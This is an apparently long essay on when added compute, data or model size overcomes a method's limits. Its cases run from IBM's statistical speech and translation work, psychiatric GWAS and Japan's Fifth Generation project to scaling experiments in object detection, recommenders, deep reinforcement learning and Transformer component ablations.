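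IBM, by contrast, took up speech recognition partly because it seemed likely to be computationally demanding, according to Frederick Jelinek, who ran the company's speech group from 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), written for his acceptance of a lifetime achievement award, Jelinek recalls that IBM feared computers would soon be so powerful that customers would need no further improvements. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing.

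Jelinek and several of his colleagues had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels. They treated the spoken words W as a message and the recorded sound A as a garbled version of it, and looked for the most probable message:

Ŵ = arg max P(A|W) · P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce the sound A. The second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. A computer can estimate both by counting, the first from transcribed recordings and the second from ordinary text. The group estimated the second using trigrams, or runs of three words. If "States" often follows "the United" in a large body of text, the recogniser assigns it a high probability after those two words, even when the sound is unclear.

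Pierce was right that a listener has to guess what is coming, but a computer could make some of those guesses from a table of word counts. The linguists at IBM expected to need a grammar. One of them, Stan Petrick, offered to "just make a little grammar" but never did. Jelinek's group was also sure for years that grammar would beat crude counts. They tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help. They also tried more elaborate models, but these helped too little to justify the trouble once vast amounts of text were available on the internet.

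A vocabulary of 5,000 words, the size the group chose around 1978, allows 125 billion trigrams, and most of those a speaker might use never occur in the training text. Simple counting gives them a probability of zero, so the recogniser is certain to get them wrong. The group therefore blended the trigram counts with counts of pairs and single words, which are less informative but much less sparse. Blending made a limited amount of text useful, and it meant that every additional million words improved the estimates.

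The group promised management that the resulting system, Tangora, would run in close to real time by 1984, and Jelinek says they kept that promise. But speakers had to pause between words, and the group trained the system separately for each speaker. As late as 2009, Jelinek described speech recognition as unsolved. Pierce therefore forecast well when he said general-purpose recognition was far away, but he was wrong to conclude that nobody should work on it.

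More compute and data would not have fixed the speech recognisers that Pierce criticised. Many of them compared each sound with stored templates or relied on handwritten rules, and a handwritten rule does not improve with more recordings. Statistical models could learn from the extra data. Later systems learned from thousands of hours of speech and trillions of words of text, using neural networks that nobody knew how to train in 1969.

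### IBM's translation paper and its critics

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the same formula to translation. They treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, and had the computer look for the most probable English original. The Canadian parliament publishes its proceedings in both languages, which gave them a huge collection of sentences with their translations.

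They submitted their first results to Coling, the main international conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek quotes an anonymous review dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer granted that Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach by 1949, but said that the field had universally recognised it as mistaken by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek remembered the review as a rejection, but the conference proceedings include the paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988).

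The reviewer had some excuse, because Brown and colleagues said in the abstract that they could not yet provide any examples of translations, so there was no performance to judge. The appeal to 1950 is harder to defend. Nobody then had a large body of machine-readable translated text, or a computer able to process one, so people could only judge what statistics could do without either.

Two years later, *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown and colleagues, 1990) presented the group's working system as a simple version of the idea. Yorick Wilks, a leading advocate of translation based on meaning, was a better-informed critic who followed the results closely. In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), he conceded that they were better than many sceptics had thought possible, but he believed there was a limit to what pure statistics could achieve. The system had levelled off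 with about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, and it improved further only when IBM added dictionaries, word endings and other linguistic knowledge. In tests for the US defence research agency, it did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, an older hand-built system, and varied more in quality.

Wilks had specific reasons to expect the ceiling. IBM's method for matching French and English sentences was right only 80% of the time. Trigrams, which are runs of three words, miss connections between words further apart, and he said that moving to runs of four would take a prohibitive amount of computation. The system already needed an hour to translate a ten-word sentence. It learned from about 100 million words in each language, and few other language pairs had nearly that much text. He remarked that generating whole novels would be trivial with chains of 75,000 words, but he considered chains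 longer than three words impractical. He also could not imagine a purely statistical system summarizing text or answering questions.

Each of these observations was reasonable at the time, and several describe a shortage of compute or data. If Wilks had treated those shortages as temporary, his list would have given him reason to expect improvement. But he was also right that enlarging the method would not be enough. A 5,000-word vocabulary allows 625 trillion four-word sequences, so a corpus of 100 million words contains almost none of them, and a faster computer would not change that.

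Both kinds of change followed. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google counted runs of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text, and translations kept improving as they added more text. They were still using IBM's basic approach, so Wilks's 40% had clearly not been its limit. Neural networks then replaced the counts. They learn which words and contexts are similar, so a sentence can help predict others that share few of its exact words. Language models built this way now work with far more than 75,000 words at once and routinely summarise documents and answer questions.

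### A million words as the standard

Even researchers who had adopted statistical methods often kept their corpora small. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that people still developed and compared programs for most of the basic language tasks on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. The average size of the corpora used in papers at the field's workshop on very large corpora hardly grew between 1995 and 2000.

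In the billion-word experiment that changed the ranking of their word-choice programs, Banko and Brill also tested a popular technique, letting several programs vote on each answer. Voting improved accuracy on small corpora, but it helped little beyond a million words and reduced accuracy on the largest corpora. A researcher who tested voting on the customary million words would have reported an improvement that disappeared with more data.

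In this case more data alone was enough, but the task was unusually favourable because the labels were free. A 2002 reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, examined the even simpler problem of estimating single-word frequencies, and found that for some words the estimate had not stabilised after a billion words of text. This is a reason not to expect raw counts to solve every problem, but it doesn't show that a billion words were too many.

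### Genome studies of schizophrenia and depression

Psychiatric geneticists had the same dispute, but their scarce input was people to study. Twin studies show that schizophrenia and, to a lesser degree, depression run in families partly for genetic reasons. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers compare the DNA of people who have a disorder (cases) with that of people who do not (controls) at hundreds of thousands of places where the genome commonly varies. A stretch of the genome where the two groups differ too much for chance to be a likely explanation is called a locus.

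The early genome-wide association studies (GWAS) found very little. In 2008 Patrick Sullivan and colleagues compared 738 people who had schizophrenia with 733 controls and found no locus associated with the disorder. Some geneticists concluded that the design was at fault. Jon McClellan and Mary-Claire King argued in the journal *Cell* in 2010 that rare mutations, which such studies mostly miss, cause much of common illness. Others suspected that the diagnoses lumped together too many different conditions. In 2012 Sullivan replied on behalf of 96 psychiatric geneticists, in "Don't Give Up on GWAS", that it was too early to abandon the method and that the field needed larger samples.

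These are the results of some of the main studies:

| Year | Disorder | Cases | Loci found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Schizophrenia | 738 | 0 |
| 2011 | Schizophrenia | 9,394 | 7 |
| 2013 | Depression | 9,240 | 0 |
| 2014 | Schizophrenia | 36,989 | 108 |
| 2018 | Depression | 135,458 | 44 |
| 2019 | Depression | 246,363 | 102 |
| 2022 | Schizophrenia | 76,755 | 287 |
| 2025 | Depression | 688,808 | 635 |

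(The 2011 study used further samples to confirm its findings.)

A year after Sullivan's letter, the 2013 depression study seemed to prove the critics right. It found no loci, even though it had almost as many cases as the schizophrenia study that found seven.

The explanation lies in how strict the test has to be. With about a million independent comparisons, many differences will look impressive by chance, so geneticists accept a result only if its probability under pure chance is below 5 in 100 million. The difference between cases and controls then has to be at least 5.45 times its standard error. For a study with n cases and equally many controls, this ratio is on average

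z = ln(OR) · √(n · p(1−p))

where p is how common the genetic variant is and OR is the odds ratio, the factor by which one copy of the variant multiplies the odds of having the disorder. A typical effect is tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 variants, each with p = 0.3 and an odds ratio of 1.08:

| Cases | Average z | Chance of passing the test | Expected loci out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.0007% | 0.007 |
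| 3,000 | 1.9 | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2.7% | 27 |
| 20,000 | 5.0 | 32% | 322 |
| 40,000 | 7.1 | 95% | 945 |

Tripling the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 cases would almost certainly make no visible difference. Going from 3,000 to 20,000 raises the expected number of detected loci more than a thousandfold. Each additional person strengthens the evidence for all 1,000 variants, but a variant is not detected until its evidence passes the strict threshold. Real effects vary in size, so the variants with the largest effects pass first and the number of detected loci rises more gradually.

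The formula also explains why depression took longer. It is less heritable than schizophrenia and far more common, so each variant shifts the odds by less. If ln(OR) is half as large, a study needs four times as many cases for the same result.

Researchers could detect the combined effect of many variants before they could identify individual loci. In 2009 the International Schizophrenia Consortium combined tens of thousands of variants, most of them nowhere near significant, into a score for each person in a separate sample. People with schizophrenia had higher scores on average. The score explained only about 3% of the variation in risk, but it should have explained none if the variants had been noise. From the pattern of results, the consortium estimated that common variants together accounted for at least a third of the total variation in liability to the disorder. This was good evidence,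 three years before Sullivan's letter, that larger samples would find loci for schizophrenia. The evidence for depression was weaker, so it was less unreasonable in 2013 to doubt that larger samples would find loci for it.

Larger samples were almost enough here, as the statistical test hardly changed, but getting them took a lot of organisation and some compromise. Formerly competing research groups pooled their data, DNA chips became much cheaper, and the largest depression studies accepted people's own reports of a diagnosis instead of a clinical interview.

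Larger samples did not support every earlier idea. Before GWAS, many psychiatrists had studied candidate genes, chosen for what was known about brain chemistry, in samples of a few hundred people. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidates for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people, and found that as a group they did no better than genes chosen at random. The critics of GWAS were also partly right about rare mutations. A 2022 study identified ten genes in which such mutations greatly raise the risk of schizophrenia, but finding them also took a large sample, with more than 24,000 cases. The number of loci found is also a narrow measure of success. Scores that use all the common variants still explain less than a tenth of the variation in liability to either disorder, and psychiatrists have yet to develop a widely used treatment from these findings.

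### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's government also provided compute and was disappointed with the results. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. The ministry created an institute in Tokyo, ICOT, directed by Kazuhiro Fuchi, and spent more than ¥50 billion. The planners hoped for machines that could translate, hold conversations and give expert advice.

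They bet on logic programming, in which a person writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them. Given the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and a list of who is whose parent, the computer can list everyone's grandparents. Each step in such a derivation is a logical inference. Computers of the time could perform perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and the project aimed for at least 100 million by having hundreds of processors work in parallel.

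The project succeeded in this narrow sense. By 1992 ICOT had built machines with up to 512 processors and reached speeds of over 100 million inferences a second. The researchers also wrote an operating system and a parallel programming language, and in 1993 one of their theorem provers helped settle several open questions in algebra. But the machines did not converse or translate as the planners had hoped, and hardly anyone outside the project used them.

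A thousandfold increase in speed had done little about the harder part of the problem. Somebody still had to write down the facts and rules, and much of what a translator or doctor knows is difficult to put in that form. With an incomplete set of rules, a faster machine just reaches the same conclusions sooner. The designers also made the language parallel to keep hundreds of processors busy, which meant giving up the automatic search through alternative solutions that had made logic programming attractive. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became so fast and cheap that special hardware lost most of its advantage.

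The planners' method ran too slowly, and they mistakenly inferred that the whole field lacked speed. More compute was still useful to AI in the 1980s, as Jelinek's group showed in speech recognition. Work on logic also continued to progress. Programs that solve large logical problems improved enormously from the late 1990s on, though mainly through better search algorithms on ordinary processors.

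### Selection by outcome

The cases of chess, speech, translation and genetics became well known because the sceptics turned out to be wrong. This selection by outcome makes them useless for estimating how often sceptics are wrong.

Case histories can make experts seem wrong more often than they are, because historians are more likely to write about fields where something striking happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts in 100 fields say more data would not help, and that they are right in 80. In the 20 fields where they are wrong, somebody eventually achieves a striking success with more data, and historians write about ten of these fields. In the 80 where they are right, nothing much happens, and historians write about four. Readers of these 14 histories may conclude that experts are wrong about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

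The bias also affects the details of each story. The Coling review of 1988 is famous because one of the authors it dismissed later quoted it when accepting a lifetime achievement award. Reviewers that year presumably rejected other papers that relied on brute computation, some of them for good reason, but no one has had occasion to quote those reviews. Laboratories that buy a larger computer and get nothing from it rarely publish that result. The Fifth Generation project is remembered only because it was expensive and its sponsors had announced it worldwide.

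Object recognition, the best-known success of large datasets, entered the histories in the same way, and so did the examples from which Sutton drew his lesson. Genetics is somewhat less prone to this bias, because researchers have applied the same design to thousands of traits and usually report the number of loci even when it is zero. One can therefore examine the effect of larger samples across all of those traits. For most traits, larger samples kept revealing more loci. For height, the search may be nearly complete. A 2022 study of 5.4 million people found about 12,000 variants, which account for almost all the variation in height that common variants can explain in people of European ancestry.

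Case histories are more useful for showing what evidence people had at the time. Belle's ratings were available 14 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and the consortium's score five years before the 108 loci were reported. How reliable such signals are depends on how often a similar curve or score has appeared in a field where more compute or data then achieved nothing. To find out, someone would have to collect the early measurements before looking up the outcomes.

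## Experiments that give a fixed method more data or a larger model

Researchers can measure the effect of more data or a larger model by changing only that and keeping the method fixed. This effect is harder to isolate in a field's history, where many things change at once. Researchers have run such experiments in object detection, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. In all three, performance reached a plateau, and a different method did better.

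### Object detection with ten times the photographs

An object detector has to find every bus or horse in a photograph and draw a box around it. From 2006 on, the best scores on PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest for such programs, rose while its training set grew. In *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015; first version presented in 2012), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues asked whether more data alone would keep the scores rising.

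Most detectors of the time used HOG features (histograms of oriented gradients). The program divides part of an image into small cells and counts how many edges in each cell run in each direction. A template is a set of weights for these counts. A bicycle template, for example, gives high weights to edges that curve like a wheel in the places where wheels usually are. The program slides the template across the picture, adds up the weighted counts at each position, and reports a bicycle wherever the total is high. Because a bicycle looks different from the front and the side, a detector can hold several templates and use whichever scores highest:

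S(I) = max over m of [w_m · φ(I) + b_m]

Here φ(I) stands for the HOG counts in image window I, w_m for the weights of template m, and b_m for a constant that favours some templates over others.

Zhu and colleagues chose 11 PASCAL categories with few examples, downloaded photographs from Flickr using PASCAL's search terms, and paid online workers to draw boxes around the objects. This gave them 81,075 objects, compared with 6,167 in PASCAL. To check whether the new pictures were as good as the old, they showed a volunteer pairs of horse pictures, one from each set, and asked which was the better example. The volunteer picked the new one 51% of the time.

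At first the extra data sometimes made detectors worse. Standard programs used a constant value for the setting that controls how closely a template follows its training examples, although the best value depends on the number of examples. Once Zhu and colleagues chose this setting separately for each amount of data, more data helped. They suspected that other groups' detectors had the same fault. Training one template on varied examples also increased errors. A single template trained on faces seen from all angles made 900 errors on a set of training images, while one trained only on the frontal faces made 470 on the same images.

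With these problems fixed, the gains still faded quickly, at around 100 examples per template and around 10 templates. On faces, the best set of templates reached an average precision of 76% after training on 900 examples. (Average precision is 100% only if the detector ranks every real object above every false alarm.)

In the 11 PASCAL categories, the performance curves looked flat when the number of training examples was plotted on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis they were still rising, roughly in a straight line, so performance had not levelled off. Each tenfold increase in examples gave a similar small improvement. Zhu and colleagues extended the steepest line, the one for motorbikes, and estimated that the detector would need 10^12 motorbike examples to reach 95%. They added that 95% might be impossible with HOG features anyway.

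They then tried another method on the same features, which most studies of plateaus don't do. A part-based model has small templates for parts of an object, such as an eye or a wheel, and lets them shift relative to one another. Each arrangement of the parts is equivalent to one large rigid template, so the model in effect holds about 10^20 large templates, all built from the same few parts. An intermediate version shared the parts but allowed only arrangements that had occurred in training.

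| Face detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 76% |
| Shared parts, arrangements seen in training | 85% |
| Shared parts, new arrangements allowed | 91% |

The best part-based model needed fewer than 200 training faces, while extrapolation suggests that rigid templates would need 10^10 to match it. However, the comparison favors the part-based models, because people had marked the positions of facial features in their training pictures. When the program had to find the parts itself, it reached only 79%. For buses, where nobody had marked any parts, sharing parts raised average precision from 56% to about 64%.

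So the 76% was a limit of rigid templates, not of HOG features. Part-based models also levelled off with the data available. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the field needed "better models" to make better use of big data, and predicted that the largest gains would come from methods that use large datasets efficiently. People who cite only the motorbike figure wrongly make them sound sceptical of data.

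*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari, 2015) combined several collections into a training set of 25,774 cars and 12,407 horses, about 15 times what PASCAL offered. Part-based detectors kept improving as the data grew, but only if the number of component models in each detector grew too. A group that added data without adding components would have seen a plateau. The larger detectors were also slow because they ran every component on every image, and most of the paper is about how to skip the irrelevant components.

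### Learned features and 300 million images

The method that made good use of large datasets had already been published. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. AlexNet learned its own features from the pixels. On the ImageNet test, its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

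AlexNet classified the main object in a picture but did not draw boxes around objects. In 2014 Ross Girshick and colleagues adapted a similar network to detection. They trained it on ImageNet's labels, then adjusted it on PASCAL's much smaller set. It scored 53.7% on the 2010 PASCAL test, compared with 33.4% for the leading part-based detector.

Much of the data behind this result was pictures of other objects. A network that has learned to tell apart a thousand kinds of object has features that also help it find motorbikes, whereas a motorbike template can't learn anything from a picture of a teapot. Zhu and colleagues had varied the number of motorbikes, which was the obvious experiment for their method but could not have measured the value of a million pictures of something else. They did mention AlexNet as a design whose accuracy might depend differently on the amount of data. But they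 called shared parts and more careful matching between training examples the most promising approaches, and the field went on to use a different one.

Five years after AlexNet, Chen Sun and colleagues at Google pointed out that models had become much larger and processors much more powerful, while the largest widely used training set had stayed the same size. They trained networks on 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of which were wrong. Accuracy on several tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and showed no sign of levelling off. Larger networks gained more from the extra data. On the COCO object-detection test, a 152-layer network improved by about 3 points and a 50-layer network by under 2.

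Zhu and colleagues had also found a roughly logarithmic curve. Their face templates scored 76% with 900 examples and an extrapolated 91% with 10^10, a gain of about 2 points for each tenfold increase in data. One of Sun's detectors rose from 34.3 to 37.4 on COCO with about 250 times as many images, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase. The tests are too different to compare the slopes closely. Zhu's group took its curve as a reason to look for better models, while Sun's group took its own as a reason to collect more data. The shape of the curve cannot explain this difference, but Sun's group started from a much better method and could get its labels almost free.

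### A fitted floor in click prediction

Recommendation systems use models that predict clicks to help decide which posts, products or films to show a user. These models had grown very large by 2022, and Ardalani and colleagues at Meta measured whether the growth was still worthwhile. They trained a production model on between 5 million and 5.12 billion examples. They also enlarged it in four ways, two of which expanded its embedding tables. These tables store the lists of numbers that represent each user, page or product, and they hold more than 90% of such a model's parameters.

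They fitted the power law with a floor to each input:

| Input increased | Exponent β | Floor γ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.09–0.12 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Training compute | 0.12–0.15 | 0.98 |
| Parameters | 0.4–7.6 | 0.97–1.00 |

Ardalani and colleagues divided every loss by the lowest one they had observed, so their best run has a loss of 1.00. A floor of 0.98 means that unlimited data or compute would reduce the loss to only about 2% below that of the best run.

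Ardalani and colleagues judged that adding parameters was no longer worthwhile, because the large exponents for parameters meant that the removable part of the loss had shrunk quickly and was nearly gone. For the same compute, a larger model did worse than a smaller one trained on more examples. Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook's recommendation models had grown twentyfold in parameters, while their training sets had grown only 2.4 times. Ardalani and colleagues advised hardware designers to prepare for larger datasets instead of larger models.

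More data and compute still helped, but slowly. With an exponent of about 0.1, ten times the data removes a fifth of the remaining 2%, or 0.4% of the loss. Halving that 2% would take about 320 to 2,200 times the data. A company with billions of users can still earn a good return on a 0.4% improvement.

Their advice applied "until a better model architecture emerges". They did not expect much from one, though, and called architecture research a short-term solution, because Hestness and colleagues had found that new architectures rarely make a scaling curve steeper.

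### Recommendation as sequence prediction

Two years later, another group at Meta, Zhai, Liao and colleagues, changed the task as well as the architecture in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024). The older models score each item for a given user and rank the items by score, an approach that *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls discriminative. Zhai and Liao's group instead treated a user's history as a long sequence of items and actions and trained a model to predict what came next, much as a language model predicts the next word.

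Engineers had spent years building features for the older models, such as how often a user had clicked on items about a given topic. Zhai and colleagues dropped these numerical features, on the theory that a model can infer them from a long enough history. An older model's predictions got worse when it was given only the raw information that the new model used. The new model did better without the hand-built features than the older one did with them.

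Simply installing a standard transformer did not work, because its loss often exploded during training on the ranking task. Zhai and colleagues designed a variant that trained stably and ran 5 to 15 times as fast on long histories. They also found ways to learn from a whole history in one pass and to score many candidate items together. With these changes, a model that needed 285 times the computation could serve requests faster than the old one.

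They then enlarged both kinds of model. They tried several ways of enlarging the older kind, including transformer layers inside it, but its quality levelled off at about 200 billion parameters. The new kind kept improving up to 1.5 trillion parameters, over a thousandfold range of compute. At the top of that range, a year of training used nearly as much compute as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For one test they fitted

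hit rate = 0.15 + 0.0195 · ln C

where C is training compute per day and the hit rate is how often the model's top 100 suggestions include the item the user went on to choose. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 4.5 percentage points. Zhai and colleagues regarded half a point as a significant improvement. In live tests, the new ranking model raised the main measure of user engagement by 12.4%.

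Meta's researchers described these gains as a power law, but the formulas on their plots are logarithmic and never level off. Since a hit rate cannot exceed 100%, such a formula must eventually fail, and it doesn't show where. At low compute, the older models could still perform better because of their hand-built features, so a small trial might have led Meta to reject the new design.

In tests on recorded data, the new model's loss was 2.7% lower than the older model's on one task and 2.5% lower on another. Ardalani and colleagues had estimated that unlimited data or compute could improve the architecture they studied by only about 2%, or 3% at most. The change of method therefore produced roughly as large an improvement as they had estimated for unlimited scale. The two groups used different data and slightly different tasks, so it is unclear whether the new model's loss went below the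 floor that Ardalani and colleagues estimated.

The groups seem to disagree about compute, which still helped the older architecture in 2022 but hardly helped it in 2024. They probably used it differently. Ardalani and colleagues included the compute used to train on more examples, which produced most of their gains, while Zhai and colleagues mainly made the models larger and the histories longer. Even when the method is fixed, a description of an experiment that adds compute is incomplete unless it says how the compute was used.

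### Where later recommenders level off

Other companies have since found that sequence models have plateaus of their own. At Netflix, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, enlarged the core of such a model from 2 million to 1 billion parameters and kept its training data fixed. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the title a viewer chose was first on the model's list, 1/2 if it was second, and so on. They fitted a curve with a ceiling to three groups of tasks:

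| Task | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 |
| Short-term engagement | 0.604 |
| Choices driven by timing and availability | 1.075 |

The model had nearly reached its ceiling for short-term engagement but could still improve on long-term taste. In a week-long trial with a million users, the largest model beat the smallest on every task, and by 22.5% on long-term taste. A model's room for improvement can therefore differ by task, which an average over tasks would hide.

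The third ceiling is impossible, because the score cannot exceed 1. Xu and colleagues attributed the excess to estimation error, which is reasonable, but the other two ceilings come from the same procedure and may be off by a similar amount without anyone noticing. They also reported that their curve's fitting errors were 15% to 62% smaller than those of the logarithmic curve. Some of that improvement is expected because their formula has an extra adjustable constant.

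The ceiling for short-term engagement also depends on how Netflix uses the model. To save time, large services often store predictions and show them later, when the viewer may already have watched the suggested title. A one-day delay lowered the score on this task by 31%. Xu and colleagues then trained the model to predict several future choices at once. An engineer who looked only at the curve for model size might have concluded that the score could not be improved.

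Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs from a Model-scaling View*, traced a plateau in a recommender's performance to the codes it used for products. Many sequence models represent each product by a short code that a separate program derives from its description. In this study, each code consisted of three numbers between 1 and 256. The researchers enlarged the recommender from 300,000 parameters to 3.1 billion, but it stopped improving at about 13 million. Enlarging the language model that processed the descriptions, from 77 million parameters to 11 billion, made almost no difference. Longer codes and bigger code tables generally made the results worse.

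The researchers suspected that the codes discarded too much of the product descriptions. When they gave the recommender the language model's full output alongside the codes, accuracy rose, and the gain was larger for a 21-million-parameter recommender than for a 13-million-parameter one. They then dropped the codes and had a language model read the descriptions directly. This system improved steadily as it was scaled from 600 million to 14 billion parameters, and it ended up as much as 20% better than the best system based on codes.

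This result has three caveats. Liu and colleagues used public Amazon reviews and warned that industrial data might behave differently. Larger language models have also usually learned more about the world before they see any reviews, so the gain does not come from size alone. The systems with codes did better on small budgets and needed much less compute to produce recommendations, so a company could reasonably keep using them.

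Practical limits can stop a company from scaling a model even when accuracy is still rising. In *Unlocking Scaling Law in Industrial Recommendation Systems*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer Alibaba argued that a sequence model that serves users directly must be small enough to respond at once and retrain continuously. They trained a large model separately, stored its answers to a fixed set of questions about each user, and passed these to a conventional click predictor as extra features. They reported steady gains up to 7 billion parameters.

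### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, usually from a reward. The networks that control simulated robots long had only two to five layers, while large language and image models have a hundred or more. Researchers had tried deeper networks and reported that they performed little better, or even worse. They thought, plausibly, that a reward that arrives only after a long series of actions carries too little information to train a large network.

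In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) obtained large gains from deeper networks after changing several other things, most importantly what the agent learned from. In standard algorithms, a network estimates how much reward will follow an action, and training moves each estimate towards another estimate that the network makes one step later. Wang and colleagues instead used contrastive reinforcement learning, a 2022 algorithm that turns the problem into classification. The network is given a situation, an action and several possible later situations, and is trained to pick out the one that followed. Every attempt supplies such examples, even if the agent never reaches its goal.

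They also needed residual connections, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish, all of which were several years old. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers so that the training signal is not lost, and layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Fast simulators supplied 100 to 400 million steps of experience for each task.

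They measured how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near its goal:

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid reaching a target | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Many of the gains came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In the maze, it tended to collapse at the wall with 64 layers but learned to vault over it with 256. Someone who saw the humanoid fall over with 8 layers would have had little reason to try 16.

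Wang and colleagues would not have found this by changing only one thing. When they added layers to three standard algorithms, performance stopped improving at 4 layers and sometimes fell. With the contrastive algorithm and only 4 layers, the humanoid hardly ever reached its target. Replacing Swish with a more common activation function, or removing layer normalisation, made depth much less useful.

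Depth also changed whether larger batches helped. A batch is the group of examples a training program processes at once, and larger batches had brought little benefit in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found the same with 4 layers, but larger batches clearly helped deeper networks. A researcher who tested batch size only on the usual network would have correctly reported no effect for that network.

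One experiment tested whether deep networks learn more from the same experience or just gather better experience. One network explored, while a deep network and a shallow one learned from the data it collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer was deep, but both did badly when the explorer was shallow. The deep network's advantage therefore depended on good data, which a shallow network could not collect.

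These results come only from simulated tasks. The largest relative gains, such as the fiftyfold one for the humanoid, are partly due to the 4-layer network scoring almost nothing. Deeper networks also took longer to train. Training time rose from 1.5 hours to 11 on the humanoid task, and from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 with 1,024 in the U-shaped maze. In two of the ten tasks, both humanoid mazes, a standard algorithm with a small network did at least as well as the 64-layer network and trained in a fraction of the time.

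### What a plateau can establish

A well-measured plateau is a good guide to spending for anyone who intends to keep the method. For example, a company that still used the 2022 click predictor would have been right to stop adding parameters to it. But the plateau must still appear after the method is properly tuned, and it holds only for the kind of data and the other settings used in the experiment.

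To show that the task itself sets the limit, a researcher needs an argument that covers other methods too. Sometimes one exists. For example, three code numbers between 1 and 256 carry 24 bits, so no recommender that sees only those codes, however large, can recover a paragraph of product description from them. This also suggests the remedy, which is to give the recommender more information. For most plateaus nobody has such an argument, and a single better result from the same information, like the part-based bus detector's, is enough to show that the method set the limit.

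A plateau is also weak evidence of how hard it will be to find a better method. Like the case histories, the examples here are mostly successes, but Wang and colleagues also reported that adding depth, which had worked elsewhere, usually failed when they changed the algorithm or the source of data. Extra depth didn't help most of the other algorithms they tried. When their own algorithm learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring, going from 4 layers to 64 made performance much worse in two of three tasks.

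## Comparisons of old and new methods at several scales

Laboratories usually try a new method on a small model first, because full-sized training runs cost too much to use on untested methods. The trial shows how the method performs at one amount of compute. Its advantage might stay the same, grow or vanish with a million times as much, but if it does worse than the old method in the small trial, nobody pays for a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out to measure how the advantages of some well-known improvements to language models change with compute.

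### Gains that stay the same and gains that grow

Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 3, for instance, the new method needs a third as much compute.

If f is constant, one small trial reveals everything. To see when that happens, suppose the losses of both methods follow power laws above the same floor E:

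old method: L = E + a·C^(−p)

new method: L = E + b·C^(−q)

Setting the losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

When the exponents p and q are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same multiple at every scale. When q is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the change is a scale-dependent improvement. For example, a method might be half as efficient as its rival at 10^16 FLOP, with a gain that doubles for each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that tested it only at 10^16 FLOP would reject it, even though it would match its rival at 10^17 and be 32 times as efficient at 10^22.

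A new method that is slightly better than the old one can still lose a small trial, because researchers have often spent years tuning the old one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out that the better method becomes easier to recognize with scale. Someone who first tried a Transformer in 2026 could implement it badly and still see at once that it beat earlier methods.

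### Changing one component at a time

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000. To find out which inventions had produced this reduction, Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all versions could reach.

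Most of the gains were small. The largest, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network normalises its internal numbers. A modern optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) gave a factor of 1.67 over a simpler one. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that reverting four components at once would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the actual factor was 1.33. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate each one's contribution.

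The entire change from an older kind of network to the modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. Adding published estimates for three changes the researchers did not test, including better training data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

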